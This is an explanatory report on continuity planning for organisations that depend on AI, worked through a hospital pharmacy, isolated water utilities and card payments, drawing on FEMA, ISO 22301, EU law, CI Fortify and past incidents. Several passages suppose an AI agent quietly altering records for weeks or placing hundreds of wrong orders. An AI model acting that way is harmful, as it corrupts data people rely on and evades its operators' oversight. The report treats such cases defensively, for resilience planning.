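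Someone also has to activate the plan. FEMA distinguishes active triggers, where a manager decides to activate it, from passive triggers, where staff who cannot reach a manager follow criteria set in advance.

### A hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI model to check medication orders for dangerous doses and interactions before a pharmacist approves them. The pharmacy's impact analysis might look like this (all figures are invented).

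| Function | Harm after an hour | Harm after a day | RTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying urgent medicines | Possible deaths | Probable deaths | 15 minutes | No orders lost |
| Checking routine orders | Very little | Missed doses and interactions | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Preparing chemotherapy | Some waiting | Postponed treatment | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Reordering stock | None | Shortages later in the week | 3 days | 1 day |
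| Answering ward staff's questions by chatbot | Inconvenience | Inconvenience | None | None |

The eight hours for routine orders come from a calculation. The pharmacy receives 120 orders an hour, 30 of them urgent, and has four pharmacists on duty. With the AI model, each can approve 40 orders an hour, or 160 between them. With printed dose tables instead, each can approve 12, or 48 between them. The minimum service level is the 30 urgent orders an hour, which manual checking can meet.

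But 72 orders an hour go unchecked and join a queue. Once the model is back, the pharmacists can clear only 40 of these an hour, because new orders keep arriving. An outage of T hours therefore needs another 1.8T hours of catching up. If the hospital wants everything back to normal within 24 hours of the failure, then

T + 1.8T ≤ 24

and T can be at most about eight and a half hours.

The fallback needs paper order forms, dose tables, a cupboard of emergency medicines that opens with a key, and a printed list of every patient's current medicines and allergies. FEMA recommends keeping paper copies of essential records where staff will need them. If the pharmacy prints the list every four hours, it can be up to four hours out of date, which misses the one-hour RPO. Nurses would have to confirm recent changes at the bedside, or the pharmacy would have to print the list more often.

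Then the pharmacy tests the plan, for instance by switching the model off for two hours on a quiet morning. It may find that the dose tables are two years old, or that the pharmacists approve nine orders an hour instead of twelve. At nine, they could still handle all the urgent orders, but the queue would grow faster and the RTO would have to drop to just under eight hours. The planners revise the numbers and test again the next year.

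### What standards and laws require

ISO 22301, an international standard for continuity management, turns the same cycle into requirements that an auditor can check. An organisation must work out how long it can go without an activity before the harm becomes unacceptable, set a deadline for resuming it at a minimum capacity, and run exercises. The organisation chooses these time limits and the minimum capacity itself, so a certificate is good evidence that a hospital plans methodically but weaker evidence that its pharmacy could manage without AI for eight hours.

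The European Union made continuity planning a legal duty for many organisations through three laws passed in December 2022. NIS2, its general cyber security directive, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, water and transport. These organisations must manage backups, prepare for disaster recovery and consider the security of their suppliers. Member states must set the maximum fine for the most important of them to at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

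The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other hazards, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the organisations it covers. Once told it is covered, an organisation has ten months to put its measures in place, including alternative supply chains, so many of these duties do not start until 2027.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is the strictest of the three. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. When they restore data from a backup, they must use equipment physically and logically separate from the system that failed. They also need an exit strategy for each technology supplier that supports a critical function, and DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include a hosted AI model.

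None of these laws specifically requires organisations to rehearse losing an AI model. DORA's rules on suppliers will probably lead a bank to do so anyway, but a hospital could comply with NIS2 by having a good ransomware plan and never practise working without its model.

### Assumptions that have already failed

FEMA advises planners to concentrate on the effects of a disruption, because different causes often have the same effects. If an essential machine fails, a spare can replace it, and the reason for the failure hardly matters. This approach saves a lot of work, and it works when the cause is lightning or a worn bearing, but not for common-cause failures, where whatever disabled the machine can also disable the spare. A French supermarket that replaced a tampered refrigeration controller with an identical one using the same password would have given the attackers a second target.

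Planners tend to make several other assumptions, often without writing them down.

| Usual assumption | How AI strains it | An earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The disruption is short | A developer may withdraw a dangerous model for months or for good | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
| It affects one organisation | Thousands of organisations rely on the same few models | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
| Suppliers can help | Their engineers may depend on the same model, and every customer calls at once | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
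| Backups are clean | An agent with ordinary permissions may have altered records for weeks | Maersk, 2017 |
| Screens show the truth | AI makes plausible false readings and reports easier to produce | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 |
| The attacker works at human speed | Agents can try many routes at once, day and night | NotPetya, 2017 |

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells a tool for detecting intruders, sent its customers' Windows computers a routine update to the tool's detection rules. The new file made the program look for 21 values when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had failed. These were under 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and many English doctors'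 surgeries lost their patient records system and went back to paper.

CrowdStrike had a fix within hours, but many machines crashed before they could receive it. A technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Encrypted computers also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. Their plans had relied on CrowdStrike, which could do little more than publish instructions.

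The CrowdStrike case is a fairly mild model for AI incidents. There was no attacker, the backups were sound, and the computers failed so visibly that no one trusted them by mistake. About 97 per cent of the affected machines were working again within a week.

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. According to Microsoft, which helped it recover, an employee had opened an infected attachment from a trusted customer about three months earlier. Hydro refused to pay, disconnected its plants from one another and told staff to leave their computers off.

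Hydro's smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium to each customer's order had much more trouble, because staff who could operate the presses by hand could not look up what to make. A week after the attack, most of that division had reached 70 to 80 per cent of normal output, but its building products unit had almost stopped. Retired workers who remembered the old procedures came back to help. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, about $70 million.

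Hydro's experience is good evidence that a large industrial company can work by hand for weeks. It also shows that working by hand depends on information as much as on skill, so the pharmacy's printed medicines list matters more than its order forms.

NotPetya spread through whole networks faster than staff could unplug them, and the shipping company Maersk was among its victims. Maersk had backups of most of its data. But about 150 of its servers held the records of who could log in to what, and each acted as the backup for the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. Maersk flew that server's data to Britain and used it to rebuild its network.

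Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, showed operators recordings of normal readings while the machines were failing.

Every assumption in the table had therefore failed before anyone had a capable AI agent, which weakens the claim that AI requires a wholly new kind of planning. But AI makes it more likely that several will fail together. In each of the cases above, people still had something to rely on, such as a working supplier or accurate instruments. If a developer shut down a model that had been tampering with its users' records, a hospital and its neighbours could all face a long outage, suspect backups and an overwhelmed supplier on the same day.

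The pharmacy's plan depends most on how long the outage lasts. Manual checking works for eight hours because routine orders can wait that long. They can't wait two weeks, so in a longer outage the hospital would need ten pharmacists on duty to check all 120 orders an hour by hand. It has four, and could borrow the other six from nearby hospitals only if those hospitals used a different AI model. For long outages, it would do better to plan a sustained reduction in work, for example by postponing operations that generate many orders, than to extend the eight-hour plan.

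### AI as a supplier

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that the first errors appeared between 6.23 and 7.45 Pacific time and each company had fixed its main problem by about ten. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

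xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, blamed the failure of its Grok model on an outage at a data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic is one of these customers but had not said whether its own problems were connected. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and OpenAI a routing error, and that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

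If the Memphis centre brought down both Grok and Claude, a hospital that used one as the backup for the other would have had a single point of failure without knowing it. Cursor, a coding tool that draws on several companies' models, also had problems that morning, which it blamed on the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times. A customer with contracts with two AI companies therefore can't judge whether one is a reliable backup for the other without knowing where their models run, which AI companies rarely disclose in full.

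OpenAI's explanation does not support some users' guess that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Still, an AI provider could run out of capacity if a rival's customers all arrived at once. NIST warned of a similar risk with office backups in 2010, noting that several organisations may rent the same backup site, which may be too small if a disaster strikes them all together.

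The September outages would have been a nuisance for the example pharmacy. In three hours, 216 routine orders would have built up in the queue, and the pharmacists would have cleared them in about five and a half hours. A pharmacy that had never prepared for manual checking would have been in serious trouble by mid-morning.

A recovery plan need not cover every AI service. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC argues that core systems should come back first, because AI still mostly speeds up work that could go on without it. The pharmacy should therefore restore patient records and dispensing before the model, and can leave the chatbot until last. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia adds that the recovery list must include whatever an AI service needs to run, such as its prompts, settings, reference documents and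 access keys. These are opinions, but an organisation can easily test the advice by trying to rebuild one service from the list.

When a model hosted by another company fails, a hospital cannot restore it and can only replace it, perhaps with a second model, a simpler program with fixed dose limits, or pharmacists with dose tables. A second model will give different answers, so the pharmacy should keep a set of orders with known errors and test the substitute on them before relying on it. If the substitute catches the error in every one of 300 dangerous orders, its miss rate on such orders is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The test is also useful when the original model returns, because its developer may have changed it during the outage.

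Tampering also makes a recovery point objective (RPO) harder to meet. A short RPO means restoring the newest backup, but Thiemann points out that after a slow intrusion this could bring the altered records back. The last clean copy may be weeks old, so the pharmacy would have to choose between recent data it cannot trust and reliable data that omits this month's patients. It can reduce the loss by keeping backups of several ages and a separate log of changes from which staff can rebuild the missing weeks.

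AI agents also make recovery harder. Yu describes the task as reversing an agent's mistakes without undoing legitimate work done in the same period. If a hospital's stock-ordering agent places 400 wrong orders overnight while pharmacists enter 60 correct ones, restoring yesterday's database would erase all 460 from the pharmacy's records, but the suppliers would still deliver them. The hospital would need a record of which changes the agent made and a way to cancel orders with suppliers.

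### Skills that fade

Yu's view that AI only speeds up work holds as long as people can still do the work without it. Braw's 2019 opinion column, *Humans Are the Best Security Backup*, argued that people in ordinary jobs were losing this ability because of automation. A researcher at the Swedish Defence Research Agency suggested to Braw that companies train people to keep inventory lists by hand. The column does not measure lost skill, but researchers have since tried to measure it among doctors who use AI.

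In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5.

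This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. When the doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the original rate. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain it equally well.

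The study makes a loss of skill plausible, but the size of the loss remains very uncertain. It also does not show what happens after years of constant use, because these doctors had worked with AI for only a few months and still did many examinations without it.

Physical skills seem to last longer without practice than mental ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' handling of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more difficulty keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An earlier meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found that people lose skill at mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy faster than at physical ones.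 On this evidence, a water company's staff will probably remember how to turn a valve for longer than a pharmacist will remember how to spot a dangerous combination of drugs.

The clearest evidence on how often people need to practise comes from resuscitation. In a randomised trial, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) had hospital nurses practise chest compressions and rescue breaths on a manikin at different intervals for a year, then tested them.

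| Practice interval | Nurses tested | Share with excellent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 26 | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 48 | 15% |

The monthly group is small, so its exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. Resuscitation is a physical skill performed under a strict standard, so the best interval for practising prescription checks may be different. The trial still gives reason to doubt annual tests, which NIST's sample policy and DORA both call for. FEMA considers a yearly review of the plan ideal. Once a year is reasonable for finding outdated dose tables or changed telephone numbers, but it is probably too infrequent to keep people good at something they no longer do.

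In the pharmacy, a loss of speed alone would be enough to break the plan. Four pharmacists who each check 12 orders an hour can comfortably handle the 30 urgent ones. If years of working with the AI model slow them to seven an hour each, they can check only 28 between them, and the fallback no longer meets the minimum service level, even with every form and dose table in place.

Monthly practice would take little time. If twelve pharmacists each spent half an hour a month checking routine orders without the model, they would use 72 working hours a year. The pharmacy could hold those orders until the model had checked them too, which would protect patients and show how many errors each pharmacist had missed. If the counts rose or the pharmacists slowed down, the manager would know before an outage that the fallback had weakened.

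Once a year, the hospital could run a harder exercise with its neighbours. Eurasia Review proposes that such exercises remove something all participants depend on and add disputed records, so that staff have to explain what evidence would let them keep serving the public. For the pharmacists, that could mean working a morning without the model and with an error in one of the printed medicines lists.

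## Separating a vital service from AI and from outside networks

A hospital can practice working without its AI model for a morning by closing one program. Practicing without any outside network is harder, because the operator first has to find out which outside connections its equipment depends on. A waterworks may rely on its head office to verify logins and on the internet to set its clocks, and staff may not know about either link until it breaks.

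The most detailed public advice on this comes from CI Fortify, a critical infrastructure (CI) programme run by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and electronic intelligence agency. The directorate's *CI Fortify* asks operators to prepare to run their vital systems for three months cut off from every other network, and to rebuild those systems completely if intruders have damaged them. CISA launched an American version in May 2026. In July, the directorate issued joint technical advice with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*.

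### From a list of pumps to a tested plan

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify — Advice for isolating vital systems* has six steps. An invented water company can show how they work.

The company first lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver water: pumps, chlorine dosing and the control room, but not billing. It then identifies its critical customers, such as a hospital and an army base, and sets a delivery target based on their needs, say 30 million litres a day. Third, it groups its machines by how much depends on them and how exposed they are to intruders, so that a pump controller never shares a network zone with the visitors' Wi-Fi.

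Next, staff map every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including maintenance firms' remote access, mobile and satellite links, and cloud services. For each connection they record the owner, what passes through it and how long the company can do without it.

The fifth step is to build isolation points, places where staff can cut a connection while the pumps keep running. This takes the most work, because the company must first replace the services that the pumps share with the office. The agencies list switches, storage, backup systems, login directories, digital certificates and time signals. For example, if the control room checks passwords against a server at head office, the night shift may be unable to log in after the evening shift cuts the cable. A certificate valid for 90 days could expire before a three-month isolation ends.

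The last step is to write an isolation plan, keep a paper copy and test it. In the agencies' example, a fictional electricity company disconnects in five stages:

1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops remote access from inside its own buildings.
3. It cuts all links between control systems and office systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other electricity companies' control systems.
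5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The agencies advise testing all vital systems together, since testing one alone may not reveal that it depends on another. For example, a pumping station might pass its own test only because the control room was still online to supply its clock signal.

Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the directorate, explained the three-month figure in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. She said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so managers have to decide what they really need. The figure is therefore a planning device more than a forecast of how long an attack will last. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the same period in its *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative* and asks operators to find their breaking points, for instance when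 fuel, chemicals or staff would run out. CISA's advice is less specific, at "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The programme also covers rebuilding, because isolation does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to keep tested, offline copies of each device's built-in software and settings, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The rebuilding part of the programme is less developed. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that in September CISA was still preparing its recovery guidance, and that the Five Eyes partners were still assessing how well organisations can isolate and recover. Three months is still a target, and it is unclear how many operators could meet it.

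### Cutting a cable or changing a setting

The Australian Signals Directorate treats physical separation as a precondition for isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no working equipment, such as a switch, router or computer. If they share equipment, a company cannot isolate its vital systems safely, because disconnecting the office network would also disconnect vital systems such as pumps.

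Software can also keep networks apart, and it costs much less. The usual method is a virtual local area network (VLAN), in which one switch carries several networks and tags each message so that it reaches only the right machines. But an intruder who takes control of the switch can change the tags. The agencies rate such controls as "minimally effective" and accept them only until the operator has built something better.

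| Method | What keeps intruders out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical disconnection | No path for data at all | Staff must do by hand whatever the link did |
| Data diode | Equipment that can send data in only one direction | Programs that expect a reply may fail |
| Encrypted link over a telephone company's network | Dedicated devices that accept only encrypted traffic from each other | The link still fails if the telephone company does |
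| VLAN or other software setting | The switch's configuration | Whoever controls the switch can undo it |

Disconnection is clearly safest, but a water company with forty pumping stations across a county can't run its own cable to each. The agencies recommend that such networks use encryption and treat the telephone company's network as hostile. These measures protect the messages, but the connection can still fail. On 8 July 2026, an outage at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains. A pumping station that relies on such a link also needs a way to run without it, perhaps with a float switch that starts the pump when the tank is low.

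Operators must keep checking that a network is isolated after they disconnect it. An engineer may plug in a laptop with a mobile connection to fetch a manual, which reconnects the network to the internet. The agencies therefore recommend regularly trying to reach the network from outside, with an alarm if an attempt succeeds.

### Finding the AI and taking it out

A waterworks disconnected from outside networks may still be running AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies in six other countries, notes that some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models to detect faults or balance loads. Other devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Disconnecting the plant for a day would reveal a model that runs in a supplier's cloud, because some function would stop, but would not reveal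 a model stored in the controller, because it would keep running.

The operator has to ask its suppliers about AI features in their products. CISA recommends contracts that require each supplier to describe these features, provide a list of software components, and state where any model runs. The operator should also be able to switch the AI features off. A supplier may not know whether a part it bought from someone else uses AI, so written confirmation is useful even when the supplier's answer is "no AI".

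The operator then chooses a replacement for each function and works out the resulting losses. The losses in this table are invented because actual losses vary from plant to plant.

| What the AI does | Replacement | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts demand and schedules pumps | A fixed timetable, with float switches in the tanks | Output falls from 50 to 45 million litres a day, and electricity costs rise |
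| Adjusts chlorine as river water changes | A simple controller that follows the flow, and a laboratory test every two hours | Output falls to 40 million litres a day, to leave time for corrections |
| Predicts pump failures | Fixed alarm limits, and an engineer with a vibration meter | Warning comes days ahead, not weeks |
| Looks for intruders in network logs | A list of permitted connections | Misuse of a permitted connection goes unnoticed |
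| Answers operators' questions | Printed manuals | A few minutes per question |

Water passes through dosing and then pumping, so the slower stage sets the output. Without AI, the company can deliver 40 million litres a day, above its target of 30 million. But if the laboratory has staff only during the day and the plant has to close at night, output falls to about 20 million and the fallback misses the target. The company would find this out only by running the replacements together for at least a full day and night.

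Some AI systems are much easier to remove than others because of how engineers connected them. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends a copy of its data out to the model and the model has no standing access to the plant. If operators switch off such a model, they lose some advice. If the model changes the control settings itself, an engineer has to provide a substitute that can take over safely while the pumps are running. CISA advises setting thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation, for example if the model outputs a dose outside the usual range. It also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants.

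### Limits that software cannot override

A simple controller can still obey a malicious command. Cyber-informed engineering, developed largely at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, deals with this at the design stage. Engineers work out the worst damage a command could cause, then change the machinery so that no command can cause it.

In the waterworks, the normal chlorine dose might be 2 milligrams per litre. If the company fits a dosing pump that can deliver at most twice that dose at normal flow, an intruder who runs it at full speed will raise the concentration to 4 milligrams per litre, the American limit for drinking water. The intruder could still double the concentration to 8 by halving the flow of water, so the engineers also wire a flow switch directly into the pump's power supply, which cuts the power when the flow drops too far. Neither device has a network connection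 or any software.

The laboratory showed why this matters in its 2007 Aurora test, when researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breaker out of step with the grid. The equipment could legitimately carry out every command. Safety systems that run on software can also be attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate cites the example of Triton, malicious software that attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

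Physical limits work equally well against a hacker, a faulty AI agent and a tired employee, and nobody has to detect anything first. But they mainly prevent damage and do not keep the service running. If the flow switch stops the dosing pump, nobody is poisoned, but the town still needs treated water. Limits also make a plant less flexible, because after a pollution incident the company might want a higher dose than its small pump can deliver. And mechanical parts can stick or corrode, so someone has to test them.

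### Ukraine's grid by hand

The best-known case of a vital service falling back on manual control followed an attack on three Ukrainian electricity companies on 23 December 2015. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia for the attack. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves and opening circuit breakers. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

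The attackers had also prepared for the companies' response. They overwrote the built-in software of the converters that carried the control rooms' commands to the breakers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies took their control systems offline, sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand, and restored power within six hours.

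SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that the attackers caused the outage by using the power companies' own control software, not the malware they had installed. An alarm for known malicious files would not have recognised the commands that opened the breakers. A person at the breaker could close it again by hand.

The recovery took much longer than six hours. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later, and Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* states that they went without automation for almost a year. The figures are compatible if the first describes early 2016. The attackers had damaged the converters beyond repair, so even a perfect copy of the converters' software would have been useless without spare hardware.

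Manual operation for that long takes many people. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, so permanent staffing at 50 substations would take about 240 people. The Ukrainian companies staffed only the substations that needed it. A company that has cut its field crews because it runs everything remotely might not have enough people even for that. SANS, a security training institute, warned soon after the attack that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

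The case is good evidence that manual control can defeat a skilled attacker, though only on a small scale. SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage as minor for Ukraine as a whole, and the attackers did not seriously damage the grid itself. Closing a breaker by hand would not restore power if the transformer behind it had burned out.

### Why a second copy may not help

In Ukraine, the attackers disabled the control link and the backup power together. Engineers have a simple formula for such common-cause failures. Take two channels, such as a main controller and its backup. Each fails with probability p over some period, and a share b of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is about

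b·p + ((1−b)·p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which disables both channels at once. The second is the chance that each channel fails for a separate reason. If p is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the total is about 0.0011. If the channels were fully independent, the total would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Losing both channels is therefore about eleven times as likely when one failure in ten is shared.

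| Share of failures common to both (b) | Chance of losing both | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 925 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

When b is 0.1 in the formula, adding a third identical channel would cut the chance of losing every channel by only about 7 per cent, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Halving b, perhaps by giving the backup its own power supply and logins, would cut that chance by about 45 per cent.

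A backup AI model from a different supplier gives only limited protection. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. AI models trained on similar data may too, so it is better to back up a model with a system that does not use AI.

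The formula was made for accidents. An attacker can repeat on an identical backup whatever worked on the first controller, so against a deliberate attack it is safer to assume that b is close to 1. The 0.0011 above is then far too low, and the backup adds almost no protection. A mechanical float switch would still work, because it has no software to attack.

### What isolation costs

Operators lose the benefits of outside networks when they disconnect their plants. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that outside specialists can no longer monitor them. Staff have to carry files in on USB sticks, which may be infected, and the machine that scans the sticks may also lack updates.

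Missed software updates accumulate while a plant is disconnected. Fortress Information Security (2026), which sells security tools for infrastructure, cites a forecast of more than 66,000 newly published software flaws this year. At that rate, about 16,500 would be published during a three-month disconnection. Only a few would affect the operator's equipment. Outsiders could not exploit those few over the internet while the plant was disconnected, but they could once it reconnected without the missed updates.

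Separate switches, spare controllers and extra staff also cost money every year, even in years without an incident. Hutchison accepts that operators will have to invest, but her agency cannot force them to because it is not a regulator.

A company might keep its old controllers as a backup because they contain no AI, the staff know them, and reusing them saves money. Old devices often have known flaws and use protocols that don't check who is sending a command. These weaknesses may be acceptable inside a truly isolated network, but they are dangerous if the company connects the controllers to an outside network, even temporarily, so that an engineer can monitor them from home.

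### Backups or AI-assisted defence?

A company could spend the same money on AI that finds flaws and intruders faster. The argument for this is that attackers have become too fast for people. Patrick Miller, who runs a consultancy for infrastructure operators, collects the recent evidence in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. Microsoft found that a group using the ARTEX agent tried to log in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases, it gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours, so a security team that read its alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent it.

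Defenders also repair flaws slowly. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already using, up from 32. GitLab sells AI agents that write such patches, and Fortress claims that its product can match a new flaw to the affected equipment in minutes, rather than the weeks it takes by hand. Both companies are advertising, but AI does these tasks well. An AI defence also protects the whole company every day, while a spare controller goes unused until it is needed.

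The reply is that some attacks will succeed anyway. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security states that determined, well-funded attackers can get into even heavily secured networks, and the CISA testers whose exercises Bennet described went unnoticed at one of two organisations. Faster patching also helps less in industrial plants, where a company may have to stop a pump to update its controller. Even if the company learns of a flaw within minutes, it may have to wait months for the next planned stop to fix it.

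If a water company has a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that stops its pumps, and a stoppage would cost $40 million, its expected loss is $2 million a year.

| Measure | Expected loss per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.0 million | – |
| AI defence that prevents half of the attacks | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Fallback that avoids 80% of the damage | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
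| Both | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |

With these invented figures, the fallback saves more, and adding the AI defence to it saves only another $0.2 million. If the AI prevented 90 per cent of attacks, it would save $1.8 million, more than the fallback. So the dispute is largely about how many serious attacks AI defence stops, which cannot be judged from sellers' claims about speed. The fallback also keeps working when the AI service is down or a storm has cut the internet connection.

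Miller favours a third option: taking control systems off the open internet and putting them behind a single, closely managed access point. He cites a count of 134,000 industrial systems that anyone can reach online. He also notes that, according to CISA's alert of 30 November, the new agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the flaws they exploit. His firm advises on such work, which may bias him, but the French refrigeration attack is evidence for his view, and this option is the cheapest of the three.

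A company with a limited budget should probably close the exposed connections first, then build a fallback for the minimum service level, and then buy AI defence for the office network, where staff can install patches quickly. AI could also help with the fallback. Once engineers have removed passwords and other secrets from the network settings, a model can read thousands of pages of them and list connections the engineers have forgotten. The engineers must then check the list. The company should print the finished map of connections, since it will need the map most when the model is unavailable.

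## Keeping payments and markets running

A waterworks can still pump water after cutting every outside link, but a bank that did so could not pay anyone at another bank, because a payment changes both banks' records and both have to accept the change. Most fallbacks in finance therefore let people keep paying for a few days while the records are incomplete, and staff correct them afterwards.

### A card payment and a bank transfer

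Suppose Anna pays by card for 600 kronor of groceries at a shop in Stockholm. *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, lists four parties to a card payment: the cardholder, the shop, the issuer (Anna's bank) and the acquirer (the company that handles the shop's card payments). The first step is authorisation, in which the shop's terminal sends a request through the acquirer and a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer. The issuer's computers check the card, the PIN and the balance, estimate the risk of fraud, and reply within a second or two. At this point Anna's bank has promised to pay, but no money has moved.

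In the next step, called clearing, the network adds up what the banks owe each other. If customers of Anna's bank have spent 10 million kronor at shops that a second bank serves, and the second bank's customers have spent 9 million at shops that Anna's bank serves, Anna's bank owes the second bank 1 million. It pays this in a step called settlement, usually from an account at the central bank or a large commercial bank. The acquirer then pays the shop, often a day or two after the sale.

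When Anna pays her rent by bank transfer, her bank checks her balance, screens the payment for fraud and sends the details to a clearing system. That system forwards them to the landlord's bank and calculates what the banks owe each other. The banks then settle these debts at the central bank. Banks settle large or urgent payments there one at a time. The euro area's system for this, T2, settled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day in 2025, worth €1,932.8 billion, according to the ECB.

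When a customer pays by card, the shop immediately gets a promise of payment and receives the money later. A bank can make this promise in advance by storing a spending limit on the card's chip, which lets the card work offline. Transfers are harder to make offline. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) notes that Swish, the phone app many Swedes would turn to if cards failed, still needs some form of internet connection.

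### What AI does along the way

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central banks of seven large economies, lists detecting fraud and spotting deepfakes in identity checks among AI's uses. Banks also use AI to decide on loans, and trading firms use it to place orders.

| Step | What AI does | If the bank or firm switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | Scores each purchase for fraud | Fixed limits have to replace the score |
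| Bank transfer | Looks for scams and for accounts that launder money | Large transfers to new payees wait for a person |
| Opening an account | Compares faces with identity documents | New customers visit a branch or wait |
| Lending | Estimates the chance of repayment | New loans wait, or staff use an older points system |
| Clearing and settlement | Usually little, since this is mostly arithmetic | Nothing at first, but engineers may be slower to find faults |
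| Trading | Quotes prices and places orders | Fewer firms quote prices, so buying and selling cost more |

The G7 group argues that the damage from an incident at a widely used AI provider would depend on how critical the service is and how easily firms could replace it. Most of these uses are not urgent by that test, since a new loan or account can wait a week. The exception is the fraud check on card payments, which has to happen while the customer is at the till.

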